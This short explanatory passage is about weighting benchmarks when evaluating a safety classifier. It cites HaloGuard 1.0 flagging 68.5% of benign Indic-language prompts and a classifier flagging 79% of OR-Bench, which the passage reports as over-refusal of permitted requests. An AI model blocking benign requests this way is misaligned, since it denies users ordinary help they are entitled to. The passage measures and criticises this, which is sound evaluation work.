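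A classifier's average score on English benchmarks can be a poor guide to its performance in other languages. HaloGuard 1.0's smaller model has an average false positive rate of 4.3% on English benchmarks. In its developers' multilingual test, it flagged 16.2% of benign prompts in the European and Semitic group and 68.5% of those in Indic languages. For a company whose customers write in Hindi, one good Hindi benchmark deserves more weight than all seven English ones.

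However, giving one benchmark most of the weight means its flaws affect the overall score more. A company's own test set is often small, and its staff may have tuned the classifier on similar examples. It makes sense to choose the weights before seeing any scores and to keep a few outside benchmarks as a check. If a classifier does well on the company's own prompts but flags 79% of OR-Bench, someone should read a sample of the flagged prompts and decide whether customers might send similar ones.
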